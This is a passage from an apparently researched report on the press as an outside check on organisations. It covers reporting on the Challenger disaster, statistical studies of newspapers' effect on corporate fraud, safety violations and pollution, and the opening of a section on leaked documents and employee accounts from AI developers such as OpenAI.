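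The next day Rogers announced that the process behind the launch decision "may have been flawed". He had asked Graham to keep anyone involved in that process off NASA's internal investigating teams. Moore and several others had to leave the internal inquiry, and on 20 February Richard Truly, an admiral and former astronaut, replaced Moore as head of the shuttle program. Moore remained director of Johnson Space Center, a post NASA had given him before the accident. He was among the officials who had not heard of Thiokol's objections before the launch, so his removal is better evidence of the need for an independent inquiry than of misconduct on his part.

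The commissioners then divided into four panels and sent working groups to Marshall, Kennedy and Thiokol, and NASA reorganized its own inquiry to match. The Rogers Commission's account of its activities describes this as a change from overseers to "active investigators".

The removals therefore trace to the article, but only through several people's decisions. Rogers called Monday's session because of what the Times had printed. McDonald chose to speak at it. Rogers summoned Thiokol's executives because of what McDonald said, and the commission acted on their answers. The commission's account of these weeks doesn't mention the press. The transcripts are better evidence on this point because they record what people said at the time, whereas the commission wrote its account months later to explain its own work.

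The press and the commission also influenced each other. Hotz argued on 10 February that publishing more than the Times had obtained would "defuse a lot of this issue". The next day, according to the Rogers Commission's transcript, Graham promised to release everything NASA had handed over, a stack of paper nearly three inches high, at a press briefing on the 12th. The commission's record shows that the Times drew another story from that briefing and that Rogers raised it at the start of the session on the 13th. Harwood describes a Times story from about the same time, possibly the same one, based on NASA documents that raised concerns about the cold. Mulloy had said on the 10th that he was not aware of any such documents at Marshall, though he could not rule them out.

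### Two engineers talk to NPR

Howard Berkes of National Public Radio (NPR) had been pursuing the dispute since shortly after the accident. A confidential source had told him that NASA coerced Thiokol into approving the launch and had given him the names of three engineers. Berkes (2006), in *Challenger*, recalls reaching two of them and the wife of the third by telephone. All three people he reached confirmed the story, but none would give a detailed interview.

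On 19 February, the day the Times published its interview with McDonald, Berkes went to Brigham City, the Utah town nearest to Thiokol's plant. He and his editor, Anne Gudenkauf, had a directory of Thiokol's employees. They guessed that the engineers on the call had offices close together, so they listed people whose office and telephone numbers were only a few digits apart. Berkes looked up their home addresses in the local phone book and began knocking on doors. Some of the doors already had a dozen reporters' business cards tucked into them. His colleague Daniel Zwerdling had been telephoning engineers' wives and discovered that one engineer was staying at a hotel in Huntsville. Zwerdling flew there. The man talked to him through the closed door, weeping at times, and finally opened it.

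Both engineers feared for their jobs and would not let NPR record or name them. They told almost the same story, down to the words people had used. Mulloy had asked, "My God, Thiokol. When do you want me to launch? Next April?" George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, had said that he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation. NPR broadcast their accounts on 20 February. Six days earlier, Mulloy had given the commission a milder account of Hardy's response, in which Hardy agreed with him about the data but said he would not recommend launching if Thiokol did not. McDonald and another Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that Hardy had used the word "appalled".

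The testimony of two men questioned separately on the same day is good evidence of what someone said, but these men were colleagues who had been through the same ordeal, and they had had three weeks to compare memories.

Boisjoly was the man in the hotel. NPR's *Remembering Roger Boisjoly* named him after his death, with his family's permission. Six months before the accident, he had warned Thiokol's managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Berkes wrote that the commission had not yet contacted one of the two engineers, "a key player" in the argument. This was Berkes's own source Bob Ebeling, who let NPR name him in 2016, since Boisjoly had taken the oath before the commission on 14 February. McDonald told the Rogers Commission's public hearing on 25 February that Ebeling had telephoned him in Florida on the afternoon of 27 January to say that the engineers were worried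 about the cold. The commission had therefore questioned Thiokol's executives before it contacted the man whose call had started the dispute. By June it had interviewed 37 people about the teleconference, including Ebeling.

McDonald's account of the debate appeared in the Times a day before NPR broadcast its interviews, so NPR overstates its role when it says the debate was not publicly known until then. NPR added the exact words and showed that McDonald had not been alone. There is less evidence that the broadcast redirected the inquiry, since the commission had begun asking for participants' notes on 14 February. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Trying to Reconstruct Launching Dispute* reported that the notes were due the Friday after the broadcast and that public hearings would follow the next week. But because of the broadcast, the managers would testify to a public that already knew what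 they had reportedly said.

### Whether the commission needed the press

The commission might well have found all this without reporters. Moore said on 10 February that his staff had begun collecting the O-ring records the previous week, for a briefing at Kennedy on Thursday the 13th. If so, the Times saved the commissioners only three days. Mulloy said Lovingood had mentioned the teleconference at the first hearing, on 6 February.

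The commissioners were also asking good questions of their own. Before McDonald spoke, Donald Kutyna, an air force general, had pressed Mulloy on how cold the O-rings had been on the damaged flight of January 1985 and on Challenger. Feynman had asked how quickly a cold ring would spring back. The dispute probably would not have stayed secret throughout the four-month inquiry, since the commission was acting under a presidential order, some 30 people had been on the call, and McDonald had written notes.

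Without the stories, the information would more plausibly have come out later or in a weaker form. In the first week, NASA's officials had wrongly told the commission that the backup rings had never eroded, and had said that temperature was probably not a factor. Mulloy left the objection out of his first account of the teleconference. The same officials might have given a similar briefing on 13 February, perhaps without a Thiokol engineer in the room to correct them. The commission was also poorly equipped to investigate on its own, because Keel had joined it only on 10 February and had not yet hired a staff.

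Three days also mattered because, until the middle of February, people involved in the launch decision could still take part in NASA's investigation of it. Lucas, who knew about the discussion with Thiokol, had sat on the first board NASA set up after the accident.

Publicity probably mattered more than speed. On 14 February Rogers told Thiokol's executives that if they had documents that would be "embarrassing", they should "tell us about them now". The warning carried weight because everyone there had just seen NASA's papers appear in a newspaper. An investigator with legal powers can demand a document only if he knows or guesses that it exists. A leak shows him what to ask for and makes it riskier to hold back other documents.

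Opening the public hearing on 25 February, Rogers said that the media played "a key role" by "keeping the public informed" and had done so responsibly. He did not credit reporters with any finding, but he said that the commission had for "the last two weeks" been encouraging NASA to disclose facts and documents. That period began almost immediately after Boffey's article.

The public hearings also let NASA's managers respond. *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, as finding it "rather strange" that Thiokol had been ready to launch on the morning of 27 January, when the air was about 40°F. The challenge was fair, although the engineers' 53°F limit applied to the temperature of the O-rings, which did not always match that of the air. Mulloy argued that Thiokol's engineers could have taken their worries directly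 to their counterparts at NASA. Kutyna was not persuaded, and said that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least have mentioned it to the pilot.

### What happened to the people who spoke

After McDonald and Boisjoly testified, Thiokol took both off their previous work. Commission members objected angrily, and Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts proposed barring the company from future NASA contracts. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Newspaper attention no doubt helped, because it is harder for a company to quietly punish someone famous. But the people who could make Thiokol reconsider were officials with influence over its largest customer.

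Boisjoly fared worse. He suffered from severe headaches, depression and sleeplessness, and some of his colleagues shunned him. His wife said one of them had said he would leave his children on Boisjoly's doorstep if they all lost their jobs. Boisjoly sued both Thiokol and NASA and lost. On a therapist's advice, he began speaking about the case at engineering schools, and did so for most of the time until his death in 2012. NPR protected his identity as a source for 26 years, but he had exposed himself to his employer and neighbors by testifying under his own name.

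Ebeling retired soon after the accident. He told Berkes in 1986, "I could have done more", and he continued to blame himself for three decades.

Cook was still working at NASA when its officials disparaged his memo. At the public hearing on 11 February, before Cook testified, Rogers made a point of saying that it was normal for an agency's employees to criticize it and warn of dangers. The commission's staff later interviewed Cook about the history of the joint, NASA's management and possible outside pressure to launch. He left NASA after that and worked for many years at the Treasury Department.

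The later stories about the 1973 booster contract had much less effect. Senator Albert Gore called for an investigation in December 1986, but James Fletcher remained head of NASA until 1989, and Thiokol and its successor companies built the shuttle's boosters until the program ended in 2011. By December 1986 the Rogers Commission had disbanded, so no existing inquiry could take up the Times's findings.

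### Columbia and the limits of the correction

The repair to the booster worked. The shuttle returned to flight in 1988 and completed 87 missions without losing a crew. On 1 February 2003, NASA lost Columbia and its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank during launch and broken a hole in the left wing.

NASA had seen foam strike the shuttle on many earlier flights. Because those crews had come home safely, managers treated the problem as a matter of maintenance, much as their predecessors had done with the eroded O-rings. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing to judge the damage, but the mission's managers did not obtain them. Once again, managers had in effect asked worried engineers to prove a danger without the evidence they needed.

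Ride, whose question had led to the disclosure of the launch-eve teleconference, also served on the board that investigated Columbia. The board treated NASA's culture as a cause of the accident alongside the foam, and compared the agency's failings at length with those of 1986. Reporters and commissioners had been able to force NASA to fix a joint under public scrutiny, but it was much harder to make the agency keep listening to its engineers for 17 years, when most flights went well and few outsiders were looking.

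## What reporters missed before the launch

NASA flew the shuttle 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986, and most Americans first read about its damaged O-rings after the 25th flight had killed the crew. Several journalists later said the press should have done better. They had a case, because newspapers gave little attention to the ample public evidence that the shuttle was dangerous and badly managed. But almost all the evidence about the booster joint was in internal files, and most of the people who had read it thought the joint was safe enough to fly.

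### A year of coverage before the accident

*Print Media Portrayal of the Culture of NASA* (Lockaby, 2002) compared what four large newspapers published about the agency in the year before the accident and the year after. Lockaby read every twelfth day's issues of the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the Chicago Tribune, the Los Angeles Times and The New York Times, and found 91 articles from the first year and 248 from the second. She noted references to what she took to be NASA's main values, and judged whether each reference made the agency look good, bad or neither.

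| Value | Year before: good / bad / neutral | Year after: good / bad / neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific progress | 48 / 8 / 26 | 80 / 34 / 50 |
| Efficiency (costs, delays, performance) | 27 / 17 / 12 | 28 / 64 / 32 |
| Responsibility (safety, testing, care of staff) | 18 / 0 / 6 | 50 / 115 / 14 |

Before the accident, reporters criticized NASA over money and delays. Nearly a third of the references to its efficiency were unfavorable, but none of the 24 references to its responsibility were. Lockaby found only five editorials, columns or letters about NASA in the first year, none of them in the Times.

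Her sample is small, so a single alarming article had only a one-in-twelve chance of appearing on a day she sampled. If one safety reference in ten had been critical, she would still have had about an 8 percent chance of finding none among 24. She also left out newspapers in Florida, Texas, Utah and Alabama, where reporters were most likely to know someone who worked on the shuttle. But if the big papers had regularly run critical safety stories, she would almost certainly have found some.

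Television news treated delays as embarrassments. On 27 January 1986 technicians had trouble confirming that Challenger's hatch was sealed, and by the time they finished, the wind was too strong for a launch. That evening Thiokol's engineers asked for another delay. In *Lost in Space*, a review of two books about the accident, Easterbrook recalled that Dan Rather of CBS opened the evening news by announcing "yet another costly, red-faces-all-around space shuttle launch delay", while Peter Jennings of ABC opened with a pun on the shuttle's name. Easterbrook pointed out that they could as easily have praised NASA for taking no chances. He thought reporters liked delays because they could recognize one without understanding the shuttle.

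### What was already public

The shuttle's troubles were especially visible in July 1985, when insiders also wrote three of the most important warnings about the seals.

| Date in July 1985 | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A faulty valve stops a Challenger launch three seconds before liftoff | Yes |
| 17 | Irving Davids reports that a backup O-ring has eroded | No |
| 19 | The White House announces that Christa McAuliffe, a teacher, will fly | Yes |
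| 23 | Richard Cook writes that a seal failure would be catastrophic | No |
| 29 | One of Challenger's three main engines shuts down on the way to orbit | Yes |
| 31 | Roger Boisjoly warns Thiokol's managers of a catastrophe | No |

McAuliffe had traveled to Florida to watch the launch that failed on 12 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 29 July, a flight controller, Jenny Howard, probably saved the mission with a split-second decision. Easterbrook wrote that a second engine would otherwise have shut down, and that NASA would probably have lost the crew. So anyone following the news could have known that the shuttle had come close to disaster six months before the accident. But the trouble was with the orbiter's liquid-fueled engines, so pursuing it would not have led a reporter to the boosters.

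Another near miss came on 6 January 1986, when computers stopped a launch of Columbia with 31 seconds to go. An operator had mistakenly drained about 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from the tank, leaving too little to reach space. According to Easterbrook, the press barely mentioned it.

Government audits were available too. On 10 February 1986, less than two weeks after the accident, The Orlando Sentinel described 1984 audits of NASA's spending on spare parts, including a $2.34 pin that federal warehouses could supply for 3 cents. By April the Times had obtained many more audits under FOIA. If reporters could do this within three months of the accident, they could have done much of it two years earlier. They would have had a strong story about NASA's management, though not about the booster joint.

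### The odds of a booster failure

A dispute inside the government about the boosters was more relevant, but harder to report. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, with members from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, was assessing two planned shuttle flights carrying plutonium-powered spacecraft. Its chairmen told a House hearing in March 1986 that the panel had put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000. NASA's figure was 1 in 100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*.

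Three professional risk analysts had based the panel's estimate on 1,903 earlier launches of solid-fuel rockets. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, objected that this record did not reflect design improvements or the extra safety margins in rockets built to carry people. He called NASA's own figure a "design objective", which the agency had reached by engineering judgment rather than calculation. He said NASA had tried statistical estimates for the Apollo moon program, but the results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study".

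Silveira's objection to the old data was reasonable, but two dozen flights could not show that NASA had achieved its design objective. The difference between the figures was also large enough to matter. Each flight used two boosters, so if each booster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 25 flights was 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 percent. On NASA's figure it was about 0.05 percent. Richard Feynman wrote in his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at closer to 1 in 100 per flight. That would make the chance of a loss within 25 flights about 22 percent.

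A reporter would have had trouble getting the panel's estimate. The panel had studied the question repeatedly since at least 1983, and people at three agencies knew about the disagreement, but there was no finished report to request. Even at the March hearing, the chairmen declined to elaborate because the White House had told them not to speak without permission. Reporters could more easily have asked independent rocket specialists how often solid-fuel rockets failed. The answer would have cast doubt on NASA's claim that shuttle flights were becoming routine, though it would not have predicted the accident.

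### Early warnings in print

A few journalists did question the shuttle before it flew. Washington Monthly estimated its total cost at $32.5 billion, compared with NASA's figure of $5.1 billion. When the General Accounting Office warned about overruns, NASA replied that money was not the most important thing about the shuttle, although it had earlier defended the project as a way to save money.

Even this skeptical article underestimated the cost of a launch and overestimated the number of flights. Its estimates of $10 million per launch and $5.8 billion for all launches imply about 580 flights. By 1986, a launch cost $151 million and NASA had made 25. The magazine acknowledged that it was relying on NASA's own rough estimates, which shows how an outsider can check an organization's arithmetic and still adopt its assumptions.

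Easterbrook had written about safety as well as cost. In April 1980, also in Washington Monthly, he warned that the crew would have no escape if a solid-fuel booster failed. NASA launched the first shuttle a year later, and every safe landing made the warning look less urgent than it was. If the odds of losing a shuttle on any flight were 1 in 100, there was still a 79 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, so a correct warning about a danger of that size would usually have looked wrong for years.

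Some full-time space reporters were worried too. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, a science writer admitted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Too caught up in NASA's PR glow?* that colleagues who covered space as one subject among many had not taken those warnings seriously enough. They had been absorbed in the spectacular pictures robot spacecraft were sending back from the outer planets.

### How the damage became normal

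None of these warnings was about the joint, and even some of NASA's leaders knew little about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Serious Discord at Top Levels* reported that William Graham, NASA's acting head since December 1985, complained that his general manager had known about studies of the O-ring problem but didn't tell him until a newspaper found out. In July 1985 Marshall had formally made O-ring erosion a constraint on launching, so someone had to resolve the problem or waive the constraint before each flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. The Rogers Commission found that neither the head of the shuttle program nor the launch director knew about the constraint or the waivers.

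In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain why the people who did know kept launching. She called the process the normalization of deviance, meaning that members of an organization gradually come to accept something that breaks their original standard. The joint's designers had expected no erosion. When an O-ring came back burned in 1981, engineers looked for the cause, worked out how much damage a ring could survive and concluded that there was a margin of safety. The next burned ring was within the expected range. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the analysis and widened the range.

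In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers did this openly, following NASA's procedures and presenting the results at formal flight reviews. The warning signs were also mixed with reassuring ones, since many flights returned with no damage. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules and risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule.

If she is right, reporters had little chance of finding a whistleblower, because most of the people who had seen the evidence thought they were handling a known problem competently.

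Vaughan's account does not easily explain the engineers who protested in writing. Boisjoly wrote his memo in July 1985. That October, Bob Ebeling opened another with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays to the team working on the seals. He also told colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the joint. These men plainly did not see the damage as normal. Yet in August 1985 Thiokol had briefed NASA headquarters that the lack of a good backup seal was a critical concern but that it was safe to keep flying. Vaughan therefore seems right about the two organizations' decisions, though not about the private judgment of everyone who worked on the joint.

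Boisjoly and Ebeling took their warnings to colleagues and managers, who could supply the people and money for a repair. Neither man appears to have contacted a reporter before the launch. Going to the press would have risked their jobs over a problem that their employer said it was already fixing.

### Why reporters did not find the engineers

Fear probably kept some other employees quiet. *Shuttle workers say they are afraid to talk about Challenger* (Tracy and Leusner, 1986) reported that dozens of workers at Kennedy were under orders not to speak to the press. One technician had been told not to discuss work even with colleagues in bars. Several workers brought up Tom Baron, a critic of the Apollo program who died with his wife and daughter when a train hit their car in 1967, days after he gave a congressional subcommittee a 500-page file. An investigator found no evidence of foul play,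 but workers had passed the story around for years as a warning. The orders are weaker evidence than the Baron story of fear before the accident, since employers had a new reason to give them in February 1986.

NASA also controlled whom reporters met. Malcolm McConnell, who covered the shuttle for Reader's Digest, recalled that the agency's rules forbade reporters to arrange their own interviews with the people who ran the program. Easterbrook thought McConnell felt partly to blame for the deaths because he had not questioned NASA's claims. Easterbrook added that Reader's Digest would not have printed McConnell's critical material before the accident anyway.

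Former staff told Lloyd (2021), for *Longitudinal Analysis of NASA Public Relations and New York Times Newspaper Articles*, that NASA's press officers cultivated influential reporters by introducing them to astronauts and letting them try some of the training. A Washington Post reporter who began covering NASA the day after the accident told her that the established science reporters had a "comfortable" relationship with the press office. But Lloyd's count suggests that the Times was less dependent than this implies. She judged that NASA controlled the story in 14 of 34 Times articles about space events in 1981, and the journalist in 19. For the 1970s, she judged that NASA controlled the story in 106 of 156 articles, and the journalist in 28.

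Reporters' ignorance of engineering is a less convincing explanation for what they missed. One of the retired press officers said that the older space reporters were extremely knowledgeable and that newspapers replaced many of them with investigative reporters after the accident. He also called it a misconception that less "cheerleading" would have prevented the disaster. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he may be right about the joint, because even a skeptical reporter would not have known about the erosion without a source inside Marshall or Thiokol.

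The investigative reporters' most useful skills were finding records and people. Howard Berkes of NPR reached Thiokol's engineers in February 1986 using a staff directory and a phone book. The same method would have worked just as well the previous summer, but editors had little reason then to send anyone to Utah. NASA had sold the shuttle as a "space bus", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *The Day Reality Rained Down*, and Lockaby noted that only two networks carried Challenger's last launch live.

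A reporter who had obtained Cook's memo in August 1985 would have struggled to convince people of the danger. NASA officials could have questioned Cook's expertise, as they did the following February, and added that every shuttle crew had returned safely. By February, seven people had died and a commission could demand the files. Before the accident, the reporter would have needed an engineer such as Boisjoly to explain why NASA's confidence was misplaced, and an official willing to delay flights over a risk that might not cause an accident for years. An article might still have helped, because Mulloy would have found it harder to keep waiving the launch constraint if the launch director had read about the seals in the newspaper.

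## Statistical studies of the press as a check on companies

The Challenger stories are famous partly because they had consequences, so they cannot show how often the press works as an external check. Economists and accounting researchers have studied that question using data on hundreds of frauds and thousands of safety violations. Their results suggest that reporters uncover only a modest share of corporate wrongdoing themselves, but that companies tend to behave worse after a local newspaper closes. None of these researchers studied AI developers.

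### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped the weak ones, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees exposed 17 percent of these, the media 13 percent, industry regulators 13 percent and auditors about 10 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for preventing this kind of fraud, exposed 7 percent.

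The media's share rose to 24 percent when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. They thought this was because reporters gain more from exposing famous companies than obscure ones. Of the 17 journalists who broke such stories, 18 percent won a promotion within a year, compared with 10 percent of colleagues in similar jobs, a difference of only one or two promotions in a group that small.

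Dyck and his colleagues counted a fraud toward the 13 percent only when the article exposing it did not attribute its information to a particular source, named or unnamed. By that rule, Allan McDonald's interview with the Times would count as a disclosure by an employee, and the leaked NASA memos would probably be credited to their source. The figure therefore shows how often reporters discovered a fraud themselves, and leaves out cases in which they published an insider's warning. It could also be too high, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the credited reporters.

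Miller (2006), in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, distinguished original investigation from repetition more directly. He searched nearly 8,000 publications for early reports of 263 accounting frauds that the SEC had announced between 1987 and 2002. The press had published the allegation before the company or the SEC in 75 cases, or 29 percent, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007). Most of those articles repeated claims from analysts or lawsuits. Reporters had done substantial original work in just over 10 percent of the 263 cases.

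In one case, Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the San Francisco Chronicle, noticed an advertisement for specialized computer equipment at liquidation prices. He called the number and reached a Silicon Valley company that was quietly selling off a line of business while telling the public it was doing well.

In Miller's study, share prices fell by an average of 12.6 percent when an article contained new information, and barely moved when it repeated an existing allegation. But the test measured only what investors learned. A regulator or a worker may first hear of a lawsuit from a newspaper, so an article that repeats an allegation can still inform someone with the power to act. The Wall Street Journal won a Pulitzer Prize for stories in 2006 and 2007 about companies that backdated stock options, which made the options more valuable to the executives who held them. The investigation grew out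 of a 2005 study by Erik Lie, a finance professor, according to the University of Iowa (2021).

Both fraud studies include only frauds that somebody eventually exposed. Nobody knows how many others there were, so nobody can say what share of all fraud the press finds. Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that Miller did not count false accusations, and that an SEC official had once said about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press, in which case some of the frauds on Miller's list were there because of reporters. Neither study could count the frauds that executives decided not to commit because they feared press coverage.

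### What companies did after a newspaper closed

To measure that kind of deterrence, researchers need to see how companies behave when the risk of a story falls. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, used the closure of local daily newspapers. They had records of 26,450 federal violations at 10,647 workplaces, such as factories, stores and mines, belonging to 1,383 publicly traded companies. More than half of the violations concerned workplace safety. The method had four steps:

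1. They identified 33 newspaper closures between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 of the workplaces.
2. They measured how violations and penalties at those workplaces changed from the three years before the closure to the three years after.
3. They measured the change over the same years at workplaces in the same state where no newspaper had closed.
4. They subtracted the change at the unaffected workplaces from the change at the affected ones.

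If penalties rose by 20 percent where a newspaper closed and by 5 percent elsewhere in the state, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of statewide changes, such as a recession or stricter enforcement. Comparing each workplace with its own past also removes lasting differences between workplaces, such as a refinery and a shop. A list of scandals doesn't allow these comparisons because it leaves out the companies that behaved well and the places where nobody was reporting.

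Heese and his colleagues found that violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent after a newspaper closure. These may be almost the same finding, despite the difference in size. Most workplaces have no violations in a typical year, so the researchers added one to each total and took the logarithm. On that scale, going from no violations to one adds 0.69, while going from no penalty to a typical one of $15,000 adds 9.6. One extra violation a year for every 63 workplaces, with a typical penalty, would therefore produce both results (0.69 ÷ 63 = 0.011, and 9.6 ÷ 63 = 0.152). The average workplace had 0.16 violations a year, so this would be an increase of about a tenth. The researchers inferred that the new violations were also more serious than usual, but extra violations of ordinary seriousness could produce the same results.

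A newspaper might also close because of local problems that would have made companies behave worse anyway. The researchers checked several versions of this objection.

| Other possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A weak local economy closed the newspaper and pushed companies to cut corners | Compare more and less prominent companies, which typically operate in the same counties | Only the larger and more heavily covered companies showed a clear rise |
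| The same | Use the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers | Violations and penalties rose after the closures that Craigslist made more likely |
| Companies in those counties were already getting worse | Look at the years before the closure | No significant difference from other workplaces |
| Something else about those counties produced the result | Give the closures random dates | Almost no effect |
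| Safety inspectors visited more often after a closure | Count federal workplace inspections | No significant change |

Together these checks make it fairly likely that the closures caused at least part of the rise. The Craigslist test is the weakest, because it assumes that the website changed companies' behavior only by hurting newspapers. The study also covers only violations that officials detected. If newspapers had been helping inspectors find violations, some would have gone unnoticed after a closure, and the true rise would be larger than estimated. But if companies moved riskier work from towns with a newspaper to towns without one, their total violations would have risen by less than the estimate suggests.

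### Workplace safety and pollution

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, came closer to testing publicity itself. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, adopted a national rule to send a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines if an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. Where it was $40,000, a workplace with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, except that the first gets a press release. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to bargain their penalties down to just below it.

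In Johnson's study, after OSHA issued a press release about a workplace, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within about three miles. Inspections prompted by serious accidents also fell, which is important because an employer can hide a missing guardrail more easily than a death. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. An earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate is sensitive to how he calculated it.

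The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that bad publicity improved safety only where labor unions were strong, and that local news coverage strengthened the effect. Unions probably mattered because workers used the publicity to demand changes and needed bargaining power to get them. Government inspectors had found the facts in these cases, so the study provides little evidence about whether reporters could have found them alone.

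Studies of pollution have found similar results. *Green dies in darkness?* (Jiang and Kong, 2024) found that toxic emissions from industrial plants rose by 10 percent after local newspapers closed. Heese and his colleagues found an 18.3 percent increase at the 862 workplaces in their sample with emissions data. *Press and leaks* (Campa, 2018) compared plants in different places and found that those with more newspapers based nearby released less, but only in consumer-goods industries, presumably because companies that sell to the public have more to lose from bad coverage.

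Campa looked for local coverage of the 20 plants that polluted most in each state when the government published its annual emissions figures, and found any for only 4 percent of them, according to Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment*. If newspapers did reduce emissions, plant managers must have been reacting mostly to the possibility of a story.

Companies supply the emissions figures themselves, so a plant near a newspaper could look cleaner by measuring less carefully or reporting less. None of these three studies can completely rule out this alternative explanation, though research on greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental record, gives some reason to doubt it. *When the Press Falls Silent* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found more greenwashing after newspapers closed, especially at large companies with good reputations.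 Public bodies may respond similarly. Researchers at the University at Buffalo (2026) studied newspaper closures and distorted crime reporting by public agencies, and argued that officials face fewer consequences for misreporting when no local newspaper is watching.

### Companies that resist or ignore the press

Local newspapers also have reasons to avoid criticizing local companies, which buy advertising and employ many of their readers. Heese and colleagues recount that Gurun and Butler found that local newspapers slanted their coverage in favor of local companies, and that Shapira and Zingales found that newspapers near the chemical company DuPont were reluctant to criticize it over pollution. Even a national magazine can come under pressure. When Fortune was preparing a critical article about the energy company Enron, three executives flew to New York to try to talk its editors out of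 publishing it, and Enron's chief executive called the reporter unethical. Fortune published the article anyway, and Dyck and his colleagues suggested that only well-established publications can risk offending companies like this.

Bad publicity doesn't always change what a company does. In a 2008 study that Heese and his colleagues cite, Core, Guay and Larcker found that companies did not change their executives' pay in response to press coverage. Pay is hard for the press to change because the people running the company would have to accept the cut. But many safety decisions also require executives to give up something, such as a launch date or a sale.

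Some companies even seem to make more effort to inform investors when newspapers disappear. W. P. Carey magazine's *Extra, extra* reports that Min Kim and Roger White expected companies to tell investors less after losing a local newspaper, but the companies did not. The finding is compatible with a rise in safety violations, since a company that wants investors' money has its own reasons to keep them informed, while workers and neighbors have less to offer it in return.

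Newspapers also praise companies, which complicates any claim that they deter misconduct. INFORMS's *Is the Decline of Newspapers Taking the Pressure Off of Corporate Social Responsibility Programs* describes a study in the journal *Organization Science* which found that the decline of local newspapers weakened scrutiny but also reduced public recognition for good conduct. Companies responded differently depending on whether scrutiny or recognition mattered more to them. Some of the misconduct that follows a newspaper's closure may therefore come from companies that no longer see any reward for behaving well.

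### A few large companies under national scrutiny

Several of these results give some reason to hope that the press can check frontier AI developers. The effect of newspaper closures was clearest at large, prominent companies, and journalists played a bigger part in exposing the largest frauds. National publications also exposed most of the frauds that the press uncovered. In the sample used by Dyck and his colleagues, The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times exposed 10 of the 11 frauds uncovered by daily newspapers, and both cover AI closely. Johnson found that one company's bad publicity changed the behavior of its neighbors, and this effect might be even stronger in an industry where a handful of rivals watch one another.

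The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI developers. Heese and his colleagues measured what happened when a county lost a newspaper, and found no clear effect where other newspapers remained. Many reporters already follow AI developers, so one more or one fewer might make little difference. There are also too few developers for a statistical study of this kind, and no group of similar companies that the national press ignores.

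The studies also depend on official rules and records. An OSHA inspector can cite a factory for a missing guardrail because a regulation requires one, and the employer can fix it in a day. An AI developer might shorten its tests for dangerous abilities without breaking any rule, and its own experts might disagree about whether the shorter tests were adequate. NASA's dispute over the O-rings was similar. Publicity can make a company try harder to comply with a known standard, but there is little statistical evidence about its effect when the standard itself is disputed.

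Dyck and his colleagues found that access to inside information made someone 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, but that the advantage was no longer statistically significant when they gave more weight to larger cases. The second finding may not carry over to AI safety. Fraud at a big public company leaves traces in published accounts that analysts, investors and reporters can examine, but a reporter would depend much more on the developer's employees to learn of a canceled safety test.

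Those employees would have reason to hesitate. In 82 percent of the fraud cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing important responsibilities. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. In health care, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive between 15 and 30 percent of the money it recovers. Dyck and his colleagues concluded that these rewards were the most likely reason for the difference, and found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

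## Leaked documents and employee accounts from AI developers

Many employees of frontier AI developers have talked to reporters despite these risks, and a few have handed over documents. Most of the resulting stories are about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company usually accepted the main facts and changed something when reporters had documents. Readers of stories based only on the opinions of unnamed insiders learned that those insiders were worried, but could not easily judge whether the worry was justified.

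### Documents that the companies had to acknowledge

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. The agreement also forbade them to admit that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's statement that she had seen the agreement.

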